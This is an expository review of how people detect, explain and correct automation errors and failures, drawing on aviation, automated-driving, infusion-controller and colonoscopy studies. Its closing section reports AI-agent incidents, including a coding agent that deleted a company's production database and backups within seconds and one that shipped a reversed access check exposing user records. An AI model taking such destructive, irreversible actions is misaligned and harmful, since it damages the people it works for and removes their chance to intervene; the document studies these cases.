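Kanaan and Donmez used the taxonomy to check the range of breakdowns in research on automated driving. They reviewed 164 studies and sorted 93 automation failure events into the categories. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, who quote the review, 82 of these events (88 percent) were interaction breakdowns in which the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. A further 22 (given as 20 percent) involved takeovers that elementary failures could have caused. Only two studies used systemic failures.

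The figures are not fully consistent. They add up to 106 rather than 93, so some events must have had more than one label, and 22 of 93 is about 24 percent, not 20. The source also switches between counting studies and counting events. These problems do not affect the main result, since two systemic cases is a very small number by any count, and false sensor data contributed to some of the worst accidents in aviation.

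The review also found that, at least in driving research, hidden modes were much more common than sudden, unexplained losses of function, which Skraaning and Jamieson had suggested were almost the only failures experimenters used. Kanaan and Donmez still concluded that many of the studies had used similar takeover scenarios. They suggested this might be because researchers have to guess how new technology will fail, realistic scenarios are expensive, some research questions do not require varied scenarios, and the usual scenarios are convenient.

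Loft identified another way in which experiments, including his own, are unrealistic. Participants typically meet a fixed number of breakdowns at random times, so they can learn only how often the automation goes wrong. In the aviation and defence settings he had observed, reliability depended on circumstances, and experienced operators learned when to expect trouble. A driver might know, for instance, that the automated steering works poorly in low sun, but such knowledge doesn't help in an experiment where breakdowns are random.

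The review's category "unexpected or hidden mode" also does not distinguish automation errors from automation failures. It could describe a car that has stopped steering without alerting the driver or one that is steering towards the wrong lane. The 88 percent therefore does not show how many experiments tested each.

### What the error/failure distinction captures

Two navigation aids might lose their satellite signal for the same reason. One blanks its screen, while the other keeps estimating the car's position without alerting the driver. Skraaning and Jamieson could put both cases in the same category because the same part has stopped working. But only the second driver has to find a reason to doubt a map that looks normal. The distinction between automation failures and automation errors captures this difference directly, unlike a classification by source.

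Dependability engineers can also distinguish automation failures from automation errors, as silent failures and content failures, and did so well before McBride and colleagues. But their terms do not account for what a particular user expects. If one pilot switches off the autopilot without telling the other, an engineer would record an intentional shutdown, whereas McBride and colleagues would count an automation failure that the second pilot has to detect. The broad definition also depends on expectation, but a user's mistaken belief is enough to meet it, while McBride and colleagues require the autopilot to actually be off.

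The distinction is least useful when both kinds of breakdown look the same. A smoke detector that misses a fire is as silent as one with a dead battery. The difference matters mainly before a fire, because pressing the test button would reveal the dead battery but probably not the poor sensor.

Some dangerous situations fit neither label well. On China Airlines 006, the autopilot compensated for a dead engine until it reached its limit, hiding the problem from the crew. Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy includes automation that camouflages a problem. They extended the taxonomy after Mumaw described a similar case, Aeroflot Nord 821, in which the automation compensated for unusual control conditions until it disengaged. A pilot might also enter a number as an angle of descent while the autopilot is in a mode that reads it as a rate of descent. The autopilot then does what it was set to do,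 and McBride and colleagues exclude wrong entries by the operator from automation errors. "Interaction breakdown" is a better description, particularly if the two modes look almost the same on the display.

The two labels also do not show how much the automation can do before a person intervenes. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, makes an automation error whether it drafts an email to the wrong person or sends it, but the user can still correct the draft. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 695 publicly documented incidents, coding each one and comparing how each type of breakdown appeared when the agent had little autonomy and when it had a lot. It considers what the people involved could understand, observe, control or repair when the trouble arose. It draws no conclusions from the number of incidents in each group, because public reports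 do not show how common a problem is.

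## Detecting each kind

Someone has to notice a breakdown before anyone can explain or correct it. How hard noticing it is depends partly on whether it is an error or a failure and partly on whether the system signals it. Either kind can occur with or without a signal, which makes four combinations.

| | Announced | Silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation error | An autopilot slowly pushes the nose down, and a separate monitor turns on a warning light | A car steers towards a pedestrian it has not detected |
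| Automation failure | The autopilot of Air France 447 disconnects and an alarm sounds | Altitude hold releases on Eastern 401, and a few small indications go out |

Announced errors are the least familiar of the four. If a program can detect that its output is wrong, its designer will usually make it withhold the output, and the operator must then manage an automation failure, as on Air France 447. A warning of an error therefore tends to come from outside the component that made the error, such as from a second sensor, a separate monitor or another person. In Baltimore County, the district's safety staff in effect announced an error when they cancelled the software's false gun alert, but the principal did not notice the cancellation.

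What counts as an announcement is also debatable. The Royal Majesty's receiver signalled the loss of satellites with a chirp that the officer on watch probably could not hear. For the operator's purposes, a signal is an announcement only if it can reach someone who isn't already looking for it. The chirp fails that test, as does a light that goes out. The chime on Eastern 401 probably passes, although neither pilot reacted to it.

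### What gives each kind away

To detect a silent error, an operator needs information about the world that does not come from the automation. On the Royal Majesty, the buoys, the lookouts' reports and the Loran-C receiver were independent sources, but the hourly chart plots were not, because they came from the same GPS receiver that the automation used. Checking whether the automation is running does not help, because it is still running during an error and an indicator that reads "engaged" is accurate.

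The operator may detect a silent failure from the automation's status, shown by a light, an icon or the position of a lever. Otherwise, the operator has to notice that the automation has stopped doing something it normally does, which is possible only when the automation would need to act. If a car's automated steering fails on a straight road, for instance, the car will stay in its lane for a while.

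An operator can detect both errors and failures by watching the world, but the automation's status display reveals only failures. A driver who watches the road will eventually see the car leave its lane, whether the steering system has misread the markings (an error) or stopped working (a failure). A driver who glances at a status icon can catch the failure sooner, before the car drifts, but the icon will falsely reassure the driver during an error.

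Watching the road is not always enough, however. In a 2018 test-track study by Victor and colleagues, more than a quarter of drivers hit a stationary car or a rubbish bag even though they were looking at it and had received detailed instructions about the system. They presumably expected the car to brake. To catch an error like this, a driver has to see the obstacle and realise that the car will not respond to it.

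### Two meanings of "silent failure"

Driving researchers often use the term "silent failure", which Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) define in *Predicting takeover response* as any case in which an automated vehicle fails without explicitly alerting the driver. This definition covers both automation errors and automation failures, which are quite different events.

A "silent automation failure" can mean that the car keeps steering but is using incorrect information about the road. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. Their 24 participants drove a simulated car along a country road, overtaking slower traffic. On each automated drive, the car followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. The path simulated a system that had not detected the motorcyclist, so this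 was an automation error.

In the second, the car stops steering and nothing alerts the driver. That is an automation failure.

The term "silent automation failure" does not always make clear which event a researcher means. In *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and Forcolin (2019) studied how quickly drivers brake when adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, silently fails. The system might have switched off, or it might still be controlling the speed but have failed to detect that the car ahead is braking. The driver has to brake in either case, but a light showing whether the system is on would help only if it had switched off.

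### A car with a wrong picture of the road

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether drivers catch silent errors more often if they can see what the car has detected and its planned path. In a moving simulator, 48 drivers familiar with driver-assistance systems each met six errors on a loop of city streets. The car never issued a takeover request. In three of the errors, the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, something hid it at first, as when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds.

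Wang and colleagues divided the drivers among four displays, which projected graphics onto the view ahead:

- no added information
- coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected
- a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds
- both the boxes and the line

Half of each group drove by day and half by night. During an error, the box around the hazard was missing, the green line ran through the hazard, or both, depending on the display. A driver could spot the error by comparing these graphics with the real scene.

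Drivers took over in 186 events and did not in 32, a success rate of about 85 percent. Those figures cover 218 events, but 48 drivers with six errors each would produce 288, and the paper's summary of the data does not explain the difference. When drivers took control, they had an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. They had about a second more with visible hazards than with hidden ones, and about 0.6 seconds less at night than by day.

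Drivers may have seen the hazard promptly despite the small margin. A driver who sees a pedestrian ahead has no reason to intervene if the car is about to brake. With this type of error, the automation may not visibly go wrong at any one moment, and the driver learns only gradually that the car has waited too long to brake.

Drivers who saw the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no added information; the average rating was 5.2. But the type of display had no statistically significant effect of its own on whether drivers took over. With 12 drivers per display, the experiment was more likely than not to miss a medium-sized effect.

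Wang and colleagues then used path analysis, which estimates how far one variable affects another through a third. The results suggested that all three displays raised situation awareness, and that drivers with higher awareness took over more often. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended. A driver who had just avoided a pedestrian might give a higher rating because of it, so the takeovers could explain the ratings rather than the other way around. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

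Drivers who saw both the planned path and the boxes rated their awareness lower than those who saw only the boxes, perhaps because the view was cluttered. This might seem surprising, because a planned path running through a pedestrian with no box is a very clear sign of an error.

The green line mainly increased trust. Drivers who saw it rated their trust in the car about 16 points higher than drivers with no added information, and those who saw both graphics rated it about 21 points higher. Individual ratings ranged from 0 to 91. The added trust seems a doubtful benefit, though Wang and colleagues treat it as one. The car in the experiment repeatedly headed for a hazard it had not detected, and a driver who trusts the car more may wait longer for it to brake.

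Night driving has a similar complication. The paper's discussion describes a "night-time vigilance effect" in which drivers were more aware after dark, but its statistical tables show lower awareness and fewer takeovers at night.

### A car that stops steering

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, staged an automation failure. ("NDRTs" are non-driving-related tasks, such as using a phone.) Thirty drivers sat in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds, with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, while the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. At unpredictable moments, the automation switched off without an alarm and left the car in full manual control. The steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, a cue the researchers chose because it was hard to notice, and the dashboard display stopped showing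 that the automation was engaged.

Each driver made two drives of about 12 minutes, with six failures in each. On one drive they only had to read out words that appeared on roadside signs, which kept their eyes on the road. On the other they also played a touchscreen game, finding the upward-pointing arrow in a grid of 16.

Drivers resumed control after all 360 failures, but a car with nobody steering will eventually make the problem obvious, so whether it left its lane first is more informative. In 50 of 356 usable cases, or 14 percent, the centre of the car crossed into the next lane before the driver had re-engaged the automation. Thirty-five of these cases happened during the drive with the arrow game and 15 during the other drive.

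Takeover times averaged about 1.5 seconds without the game and 2.2 seconds with it. (One sentence in the results swaps these averages, but the paper consistently reports that the game slowed drivers.) At 70 mph, a car travels nearly 70 metres in 2.2 seconds.

Drivers took 2.4 seconds to respond when the automation failed on a straight section but only 1.5 seconds on a curve, which is good evidence for the role of missing effects in detection. On a curve the car soon points the wrong way, so the driver can see that the automation is no longer steering, while on a straight the car carries on much as before. Curves were still more dangerous despite the earlier detection, accounting for 32 of the 50 lane departures, because drivers had more to correct.

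Mole and colleagues also found that drivers' responses to silent steering failures depended on how severe the failure was and how much else they had to think about.

Eye-tracking showed that in the ten seconds before a failure, drivers who were not playing the game directed 19 percent of their fixations at the area containing the status display and the steering wheel. This rose to 33 percent in the two seconds afterwards. For drivers playing the game, the share rose from 9 to 25 percent. The most likely explanation is that many drivers felt or saw the car move and then looked down to check whether the automation was still on. That check would have revealed the failure here, but in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a similar check would have shown that the system was working.

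The detection rates in these two experiments, 100 percent for failures and 85 percent for errors, are not directly comparable because Wang's drivers had only until the moment of collision to respond, while Louw's had as long as they needed. The takeover times in the two experiments also start from different events, since Louw and colleagues could time responses from the instant the automation stopped, but an undetected pedestrian provides no such instant. A fair comparison would need both kinds of breakdown in the same simulator, with the same people and the same time limit.

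### What a warning adds

Louw and colleagues found that their drivers in Leeds, who got no warning, took over faster than the averages in a 2018 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which pooled takeover times from 93 studies. Those averages were 2.5 seconds for drivers with no other task and 3.1 seconds for drivers busy with something that occupied their eyes and hands. The result is surprising because one would expect a takeover request to speed drivers up.

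This does not show that warnings are useless. Louw's drivers knew that failures were coming and met one about every two minutes. Their response times fell from 2.2 seconds for the first failure in a set to 1.6 for the third, which suggests they were learning to expect failures. Louw and colleagues do not say whether every study in the meta-analysis gave a takeover request. A driver with ten seconds' notice may also sensibly use some of it to look around before touching the wheel.

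*Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968) offers a much better comparison, because it tested both kinds of breakdown with and without a warning. Eighteen experienced pilots each flew 39 landing approaches in a Boeing 707 simulator with frosted windows. On many approaches, the autopilot broke down in either pitch or roll below 450 feet. Sometimes it just stopped responding to its signals. At other times it also moved the controls by itself, so that the aircraft slowly pitched or rolled, at about a quarter of a degree per second. The first kind of breakdown was an automation failure, and the second is best classed as an automation error, since the autopilot was still flying the aircraft, but wrongly.

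The pilots flew with three levels of warning. At the first, they had only their ordinary instruments. At the second, a caution light came on but did not show what was wrong. At the third, a panel also showed which part of the autopilot had broken down. The warnings came five seconds after the breakdown, to allow for the time a real monitor would need to confirm it. A breakdown counted as missed if the pilot had not noticed it within 30 seconds. Each figure for misses in the table is out of 72.

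| Warning | Dead autopilot: missed | Dead autopilot: average response | Drifting autopilot: missed | Drifting autopilot: average response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 | 15.7 s | 2 | 7.2 s |
| Caution light | 16 | 14.3 s | 2 | 6.8 s |
| Caution light and panel | 2 | 8.4 s | 1 | 7.2 s |

Without a warning, pilots missed 29 percent of the failures but only 3 percent of the errors, so a stopped autopilot was harder to notice than a drifting one. Pilots could notice the drifting autopilot because it moved the aircraft, while an aircraft whose autopilot had stopped stayed roughly on its path until something disturbed it. By the time pilots responded to an unannounced failure, the aircraft had descended an average of 146 feet. That is about a third of the available height if the failure came at 450 feet, and more if it came lower.

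The caution light alone helped little. It alerted pilots that something was wrong, but they still had to find a dead function among instruments that looked almost normal. With the light, they missed slightly fewer failures but made slightly more false reports and wrong identifications, and Vreuls and colleagues suspected that the pilots were guessing. The panel helped a lot because it removed the need to search. Neither warning helped much with the drifting autopilot, because pilots noticed the problem at about the time the warning arrived.

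All the pilots flew without warnings first, so practice could explain some of the later improvement. Practice cannot easily explain the gap between the caution light and the panel, because half the pilots used the light first and half used the panel first. The simulator also did not move. In a real aircraft, pilots might have felt the autopilot drifting sooner, which would have widened the difference between the two kinds of breakdown.

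The experiment included another failure that is hard to notice. At 50 feet, the autopilot is supposed to start raising the nose for touchdown, and a light comes on to confirm it. On some approaches this function did not engage, and the only indication was that the light stayed off. Vreuls and colleagues concluded that such lights were inadequate as warnings below 200 feet. The pilot would have almost no time to notice that the light had not come on and respond.

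Errors can be just as hard to detect if they develop slowly. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment by Beringer and Harris in which 24 pilots of light aircraft faced several malfunctions. When the autopilot suddenly rolled the aircraft, they responded within 1.1 to 4.9 seconds. When it pitched the aircraft down at a fifth of a degree per second, some took as long as 74 seconds. The fastest response to the slow pitch came after a third of a second, when the aircraft had moved less than a tenth of a degree, so that pilot probably touched the controls by chance.

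Pilots took longest to respond, up to 263 seconds, when the attitude indicator gradually drifted. Pilots who cannot see the horizon rely on this instrument to check what the aircraft is doing. When it is wrong, they lose their main independent source of that information and have to notice that the indicator disagrees with the other instruments.

The kind of breakdown determines where the evidence is, but these times and the results from the 707 simulator suggest that it does not by itself determine how quickly people detect the breakdown. How soon the evidence becomes noticeable depends on how fast the aircraft or car departs from what the operator expects.

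### Monitoring automation that usually works

People in all these experiments expected trouble, but outside the laboratory an operator may watch automation work correctly for months. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that this makes supervising a car a vigilance task, in which a person has to stay attentive for long periods to detect rare and unpredictable events. Psychologists have long known that people do this badly. The events in that study were hazards that the automation might not detect, so they were potential automation errors.

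The best-known experiments on monitoring come from Raja Parasuraman and colleagues. In one that Gawron summarises, participants performed a tracking task and managed a fuel system by hand while looking after a set of engine instruments. Some watched for engine malfunctions themselves and detected 70 percent of them. Others had automation to do this and only had to catch the malfunctions it did not handle, of which they detected fewer than 40 percent. Pilots did better in the automated condition, but detected fewer than 60 percent.

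These breakdowns were automation errors, because the program was still running when it missed them, although researchers usually call them "automation failures". The instruments gave participants an independent view of the engine the whole time, but two other tasks competed for their attention.

A crashed program would have looked the same to these participants, unless a status light had revealed the crash.

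Past reliability also affects how well people monitor. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in 1993 that people caught far fewer of the automation's misses when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. Someone who has seen the automation perform unevenly has a reason to keep checking. Gawron describes another experiment in which the more reliable the automation was, the fewer of its breakdowns people detected. Designers who make automation more reliable therefore reduce the number of breakdowns but also make each remaining one more likely to go unnoticed.

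More reliable automation can still leave fewer malfunctions undetected, even if the operator catches a smaller share of those it misses. Suppose, hypothetically, that automation misses 10 malfunctions in 1,000 and the operator catches 7 of them, leaving 3 undetected. If a better version misses only 2 and the operator catches neither, 2 go undetected. But if the better version misses 4 and the operator catches none, 4 go undetected, one more than before. An operator's detection rate therefore means little without the automation's failure rate.

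Studies conflict on whether people detect problems better when they control the system by hand. Kessel and Wickens found that people tracking a moving target detected a change in the system's behaviour faster and more accurately when they were steering than when they were watching an autopilot steer. But when Ephrath and Curry tested 15 professional pilots landing a simulated aircraft, the pilots missed failures only in the part of the flying they were doing by hand. Vreuls and colleagues also found that pilots became worse at detecting faults once they had to control one axis manually.

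Rouse suggested in 1981 that both results could be right. Manual control would help if the controls give useful clues and the person has attention to spare, and would otherwise only add work. This fits the experiments fairly well, because tracking a target on a screen is much simpler than landing an airliner. In Kessel and Wickens's experiments, though, the system being steered had changed, while the automation had not broken down. Those experiments show how well people notice that a vehicle has begun to handle differently, which is not quite the same as noticing that its autopilot is wrong or has stopped.

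The first breakdown a person ever meets is the most realistic case and the hardest to study. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman gave each participant a single breakdown in a session. The breakdown was again a miss by the engine-monitoring program, and participants were less likely to catch it late in the session than early on.

Few experiments take this form because it requires many participants. Each participant can be surprised only once, and so contributes a single yes or no. If 12 of 24 participants notice the breakdown, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. Giving each participant 12 breakdowns, as Louw and colleagues did, produces far more data, but by the second or third, participants are expecting another.

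## Explaining and correcting each kind

After an operator notices a breakdown, the remaining work depends heavily on whether the automation has stopped or is still acting. McBride and colleagues illustrate automation failures with a medical infusion controller that turns itself off. The same controller could also keep running but at the wrong rate, which would be an automation error.

### One controller, two breakdowns

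During major surgery, a patient's blood pressure can fall low enough to injure organs. An anaesthetist can raise it by pumping norepinephrine, a drug that narrows blood vessels, into a vein. An automatic controller compares readings from a pressure sensor with a target and adjusts the pump to bring the pressure closer to the target. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reviews such controllers. Studies in major surgery and critical care reported low blood pressure less than 2 percent of the time with a controller, compared with 12 to 26 percent when clinicians set the dose by hand.

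Suppose the target blood pressure is 75 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). In the first breakdown, the sensor's cable comes loose. The controller stops the pump, switches itself off and sounds an alarm. The patient's pressure begins to fall as the drug wears off.

In the second, a nurse lowers the operating table by 20 centimetres but leaves the sensor on its stand. A fluid-filled tube connects the sensor to an artery, so a sensor 20 centimetres too high reads about 15 mmHg too low. The reading drops from 75 to 60, and the controller increases the dose until the reading returns to 75. The patient's true pressure is now 90. The screen shows a brief dip followed by a steady line, as it would if the controller had corrected a real fall in pressure. The anaesthetist discovers the problem only when she takes a routine reading with an arm cuff.

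### Working out what has happened

After the shutdown, the anaesthetist needs to know why the controller stopped and whether she can restart it. The machine can often show this information. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends, in its non-binding guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), that a device display why it left automatic control and how to resolve the problem. The cause may be an unplugged cable, which takes a moment to fix, but it may also lie with the patient. In an early trial that Felippe and colleagues describe, monitoring problems interrupted automatic control in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering spoiled the cuff readings. Restarting the controller would achieve little while the patient was still shivering.

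Restarting automatic control can also cause problems. Many controllers base part of their response on the sum of past differences between the reading and the target. If that sum keeps growing while readings are missing, the controller may give too much drug when it resumes, unless its designers guarded against this. The controller also has no record of any drug the anaesthetist gave by other means while automatic control was off. The FDA therefore recommends that the device prompt the user for this information before automatic control resumes, so that its safety limits still hold.

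The wrong dose is harder to explain because the anaesthetist first has to find out what the patient's blood pressure really is. The cuff shows 90 and the sensor 75, and either could be wrong, since a badly placed cuff also gives false readings. She might repeat the cuff reading and check the height of the sensor.

Next she needs to know how long the dose has been wrong, so she can judge how much extra drug the patient has received and what the high pressure may have done. If the controller has a log, it can help. The sudden dip that looked like a fall in the patient's pressure now shows when the table moved.

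She also has to work out which other outputs share the cause. The monitor's display, its pressure alarms and the patient's electronic record may all use the same sensor, in which case they would agree with one another and all be wrong, like the map and the chart plots on the Royal Majesty.

The cause may not be clear from the pressure alone. Felippe and colleagues point out that a sensor dropping out, a controller overreacting to noise and a pump carrying out commands late can all produce the same pattern. These faults need different remedies. If the anaesthetist wrongly blames the controller, switches it off and adjusts the pump by hand until the monitor shows 75, the patient's pressure will still be 90.

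Some evidence suggests that operators do little diagnosis when they are busy. Nikolic and Sarter, in *Flight Deck Disturbance Management*, had 12 airline pilots fly a one-hour simulator scenario with three demanding events involving the automation. The pilots seldom tried to diagnose what had gone wrong, partly because of a lack of time and partly because of gaps in their knowledge of the system. They often used inefficient, general-purpose recovery methods and relied on high levels of automation to deal with the consequences. The researchers chose events likely to cause pilot errors, so the study is only indirect evidence about errors that begin in the automation.

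False alarms slow diagnosis further. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 39 maritime students diagnosed disturbances in an automated system. When some alarms were false, students checked the system more often but took longer to solve problems, partly because they worked on the problems one at a time. An anaesthetist who has dealt with several false pressure alarms might similarly take longer to reach the real problem.

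### When correction can come first

An operator doesn't always have to explain a breakdown before correcting it, as Pritchett argued about pilots. Whether the operator can correct it first depends on how quickly harm follows and whether the operator has one safe action that suits every likely cause.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered how to respond to failures in industrial processes that leave operators different amounts of time to act. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the process should shut down automatically. If nothing will go badly wrong for several minutes, the operator has time to think. If a breakdown does its damage within seconds, only a reliable automatic response is fast enough, and engineers who cannot provide one should not build the process if its failure would be unacceptable. Between these extremes, operators can "buy time" with manual responses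 that they have practised until they need little thought. Bainbridge added that this requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator and enough knowledge of possible failures to be sure that the responses cover every category.

After the shutdown, the anaesthetist can gain time by setting the pump to the last rate the controller used, even if she does not know about the cable. Some controllers do something similar automatically. In one of the FDA's examples, a device that loses its sensor alerts the user and continues to give the drug at a preset rate. This is still an automation failure because the device has stopped adjusting the rate, but the patient still receives the drug.

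The last rate is a good starting point only if the controller was working correctly until it stopped. Bad readings might have distorted the dose for a while before the controller rejected them, just as the autopilot on Air France 447 received false airspeed readings before it disconnected.

After an automation error, keeping the last rate would prolong the overdose. The anaesthetist must know the true pressure, or at least that the pressure is too high, before she can choose a better rate. She could switch to manual control, reduce the dose and check the effect with the cuff, then find out why the sensor misread once the patient is stable. So she has to understand what is happening to the patient before she corrects the error, but can often leave explaining the machine's fault until afterwards.

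Acting before finding the faulty part can also lead an operator to switch off the wrong thing. In the Boeing 707 simulator experiment by Vreuls and colleagues, some pilots misidentified whether pitch or roll control had broken down, some disengaged the wrong one, and others disengaged the whole autopilot. Gawron lists all three as inappropriate responses, which seems harsh on the pilots who disengaged everything. Near the ground, it may be reasonable to give up the working half of the autopilot to be sure of removing the faulty half, even though this means more flying by hand.

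### Taking over by hand

When automation fails, the operator has to take over its work, often immediately. Bainbridge observed that experienced process operators reach a new setting smoothly with few actions, whereas inexperienced operators overshoot and swing back and forth around it. Manual skills deteriorate without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may now perform like a beginner.

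Such judgement is important with norepinephrine because, according to Felippe and colleagues, a change in the infusion rate takes three to five minutes to affect blood pressure. An anaesthetist who is out of practice might raise the dose, see no change after a minute and raise it again. When both increases take effect, the pressure overshoots. Bainbridge noted that an operator in this position also finds it hard to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the process or from a poor last adjustment. Having to correct earlier adjustments adds to the workload. Since operators usually take over when something unusual is happening, Bainbridge argued that they need to be more skilled and less busy than average.

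The operator may lack a sense of the current state of the process as well as skill. Bainbridge observed that manual operators sometimes arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. After a sudden shutdown, the anaesthetist has no time for this. The FDA recommends showing her how much drug the device has delivered and the history of the patient's vital signs, which should help.

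The dose history matters because good automatic control can hide a patient's decline. If a patient is slowly losing blood, the controller may keep the pressure at 75 by steadily raising the dose, so the low-pressure alarm never sounds. The autopilot on China Airlines 006 hid the effect of a failed engine in much the same way. When the controller stops, the anaesthetist takes over a patient who is sicker than the pressure reading suggested.

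Recent medical studies disagree about whether working with an AI aid leaves doctors less able to manage without it. The two main studies both concern colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible polyps, growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results of Budzyń and colleagues, who found that doctors working without AI detected adenomas, a type of polyp, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before their clinics began using AI routinely and 22.4 percent afterwards. Because the study only compared results before and after that point, another change over the same period, such as in the mix of patients, could explain some or all of the fall.

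In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the AI aid, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
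| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The aid helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases, so there was no sign that the doctors had lost or gained skill. In the last phase, three inexperienced doctors with low detection rates did only 56 colonoscopies between them, which helped raise their group's average to 36.3 percent. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the group's apparent lasting improvement almost disappeared.

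The trial does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows any result between a fall to about 23 percent and a rise to about 31 percent. A fall to 23 percent would be nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported, although the two studies counted different kinds of polyp.

Neither study tests Bainbridge's argument very directly. The doctors still steered the camera and inspected the bowel themselves while the software was running, whereas the operators she described had stopped controlling the process. The Norwegian doctors also knew the software was gone, so its removal was a planned withdrawal, not an automation failure. The trial could not show how well they would cope if the software crashed halfway through an examination.

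How people use an aid may matter as much as how long they use it. In a second experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier, which Gawron also describes, 30 maritime students diagnosed disturbances with the help of an aid. One system required them to enter values from the affected subsystems, and the other did the whole diagnosis automatically. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic system took more incorrect actions. After the researchers removed the aids, students who had entered values themselves solved problems in a more structured way. This fits Bainbridge's view that people retain the skills they use, since these students had kept practising part of the diagnosis.

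The FDA suggests that trainees may need to experience automation failures, missed alerts and their own complacency during practice. But even good training would not make an anaesthetist as good as the controller at managing blood pressure. In the studies, patients had low pressure more often under working clinicians, whose skills had not faded, than under the controllers.

### Overriding a system that is still acting

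After an automation error, the operator has to stop or redirect the machine and also do its work. Gawron describes a simulator study by Beringer in which 29 pilots dealt with autopilot and trim malfunctions. Some disconnected the automation immediately, while others overpowered it by hand. A pilot who overpowers an autopilot has to keep working against it while it stays engaged.

The anaesthetist has a similar choice. Stopping the pump would end the overdose, but the patient still needs some norepinephrine. If the log shows when the table moved, she can return to the rate the controller was using just before then. Or she can leave the controller on and move the sensor to the right height, which will make the reading jump to 90 and the controller reduce the dose itself. This is probably the neatest correction, but it depends on a full explanation, and she would have to watch that the controller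 did not cut the dose too sharply.

People who override automation may also correct it too little. In the 2024 experiment *Putting a human in the loop*, people reviewed an algorithm's estimates of others' performance, given as percentiles. They adjusted 64 percent of the estimates with smaller errors and 60 percent of those with large errors (at least 26 percentiles from the truth). When they adjusted an estimate with a large error, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average. An adjustment of that size, even in the right direction, would leave an error of more than 16 percentiles. Part of the problem may be that participants didn't know which errors were large, but the result still suggests that operators who intervene should check whether they have corrected enough.

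Correcting the fault may not undo the harm already done. Norepinephrine cannot be removed from a patient, but its effect fades within minutes once the dose falls. A long-acting drug could go on affecting the patient for hours. If the high pressure has caused bleeding, correcting the dose will not reverse it. A shutdown can also do lasting harm if low pressure injures an organ, but the anaesthetist then has only to restore what was missing and treat the consequences, without waiting for excess drug to wear off.

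### When AI agents go wrong

Undoing becomes a larger part of the work when the automation can delete files, spend money or contact other people. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* provides the broadest collection of such cases. The researchers searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents for AI agents and removed duplicates, which left 950. They then excluded cases that did not involve a real agent, did no actual harm or did not arise in the agent's dealings with people. Of the 695 that remained, they classed 453 as low autonomy, meaning a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning the agent took the lead.

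They sorted the incidents into 12 types of breakdown, and an incident could belong to several. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents and agreed well. However, 23 of 280 sampled records that the search had passed over also qualified, which suggests that it missed more than 200 incidents in all. None of the 23 required a new type.

Four of the types concern what happens after something goes wrong. The study calls all four "failures", but most of the incidents behind them were automation errors, because the agent was still working.

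| What went wrong afterwards | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody noticed before the error affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| People could see the problem but had no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over control did not work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Those affected could not undo or repair the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

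In the 114 undetected cases at low autonomy, the error was most often in a finished output that looked like a correct one. The consultancy Deloitte gave an Australian government department a A$440,000 report containing invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found them after publication. A reader who finds one invented reference has good reason to check all the others, just as the anaesthetist with the misplaced sensor has to ask what else came from the same source.

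When automation has more autonomy, its errors can spread before anyone notices them. A coding agent from the company Lovable wrote a reversed access check that admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw. One exposed 18,697 user records, and correcting the code would not make them private again.

These cases include only errors that somebody eventually noticed. The databases also overrepresent dramatic incidents, and the high-autonomy cases are mostly more recent, so the counts don't reliably show how much autonomy contributes to each problem. Still, it makes sense that 54 of the 60 cases with no time to intervene involved high autonomy, because an agent that carries out many steps between check-ins can finish before its user has read about the first. For example, a coding agent in the program Cursor deleted the production database and backups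 of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds.

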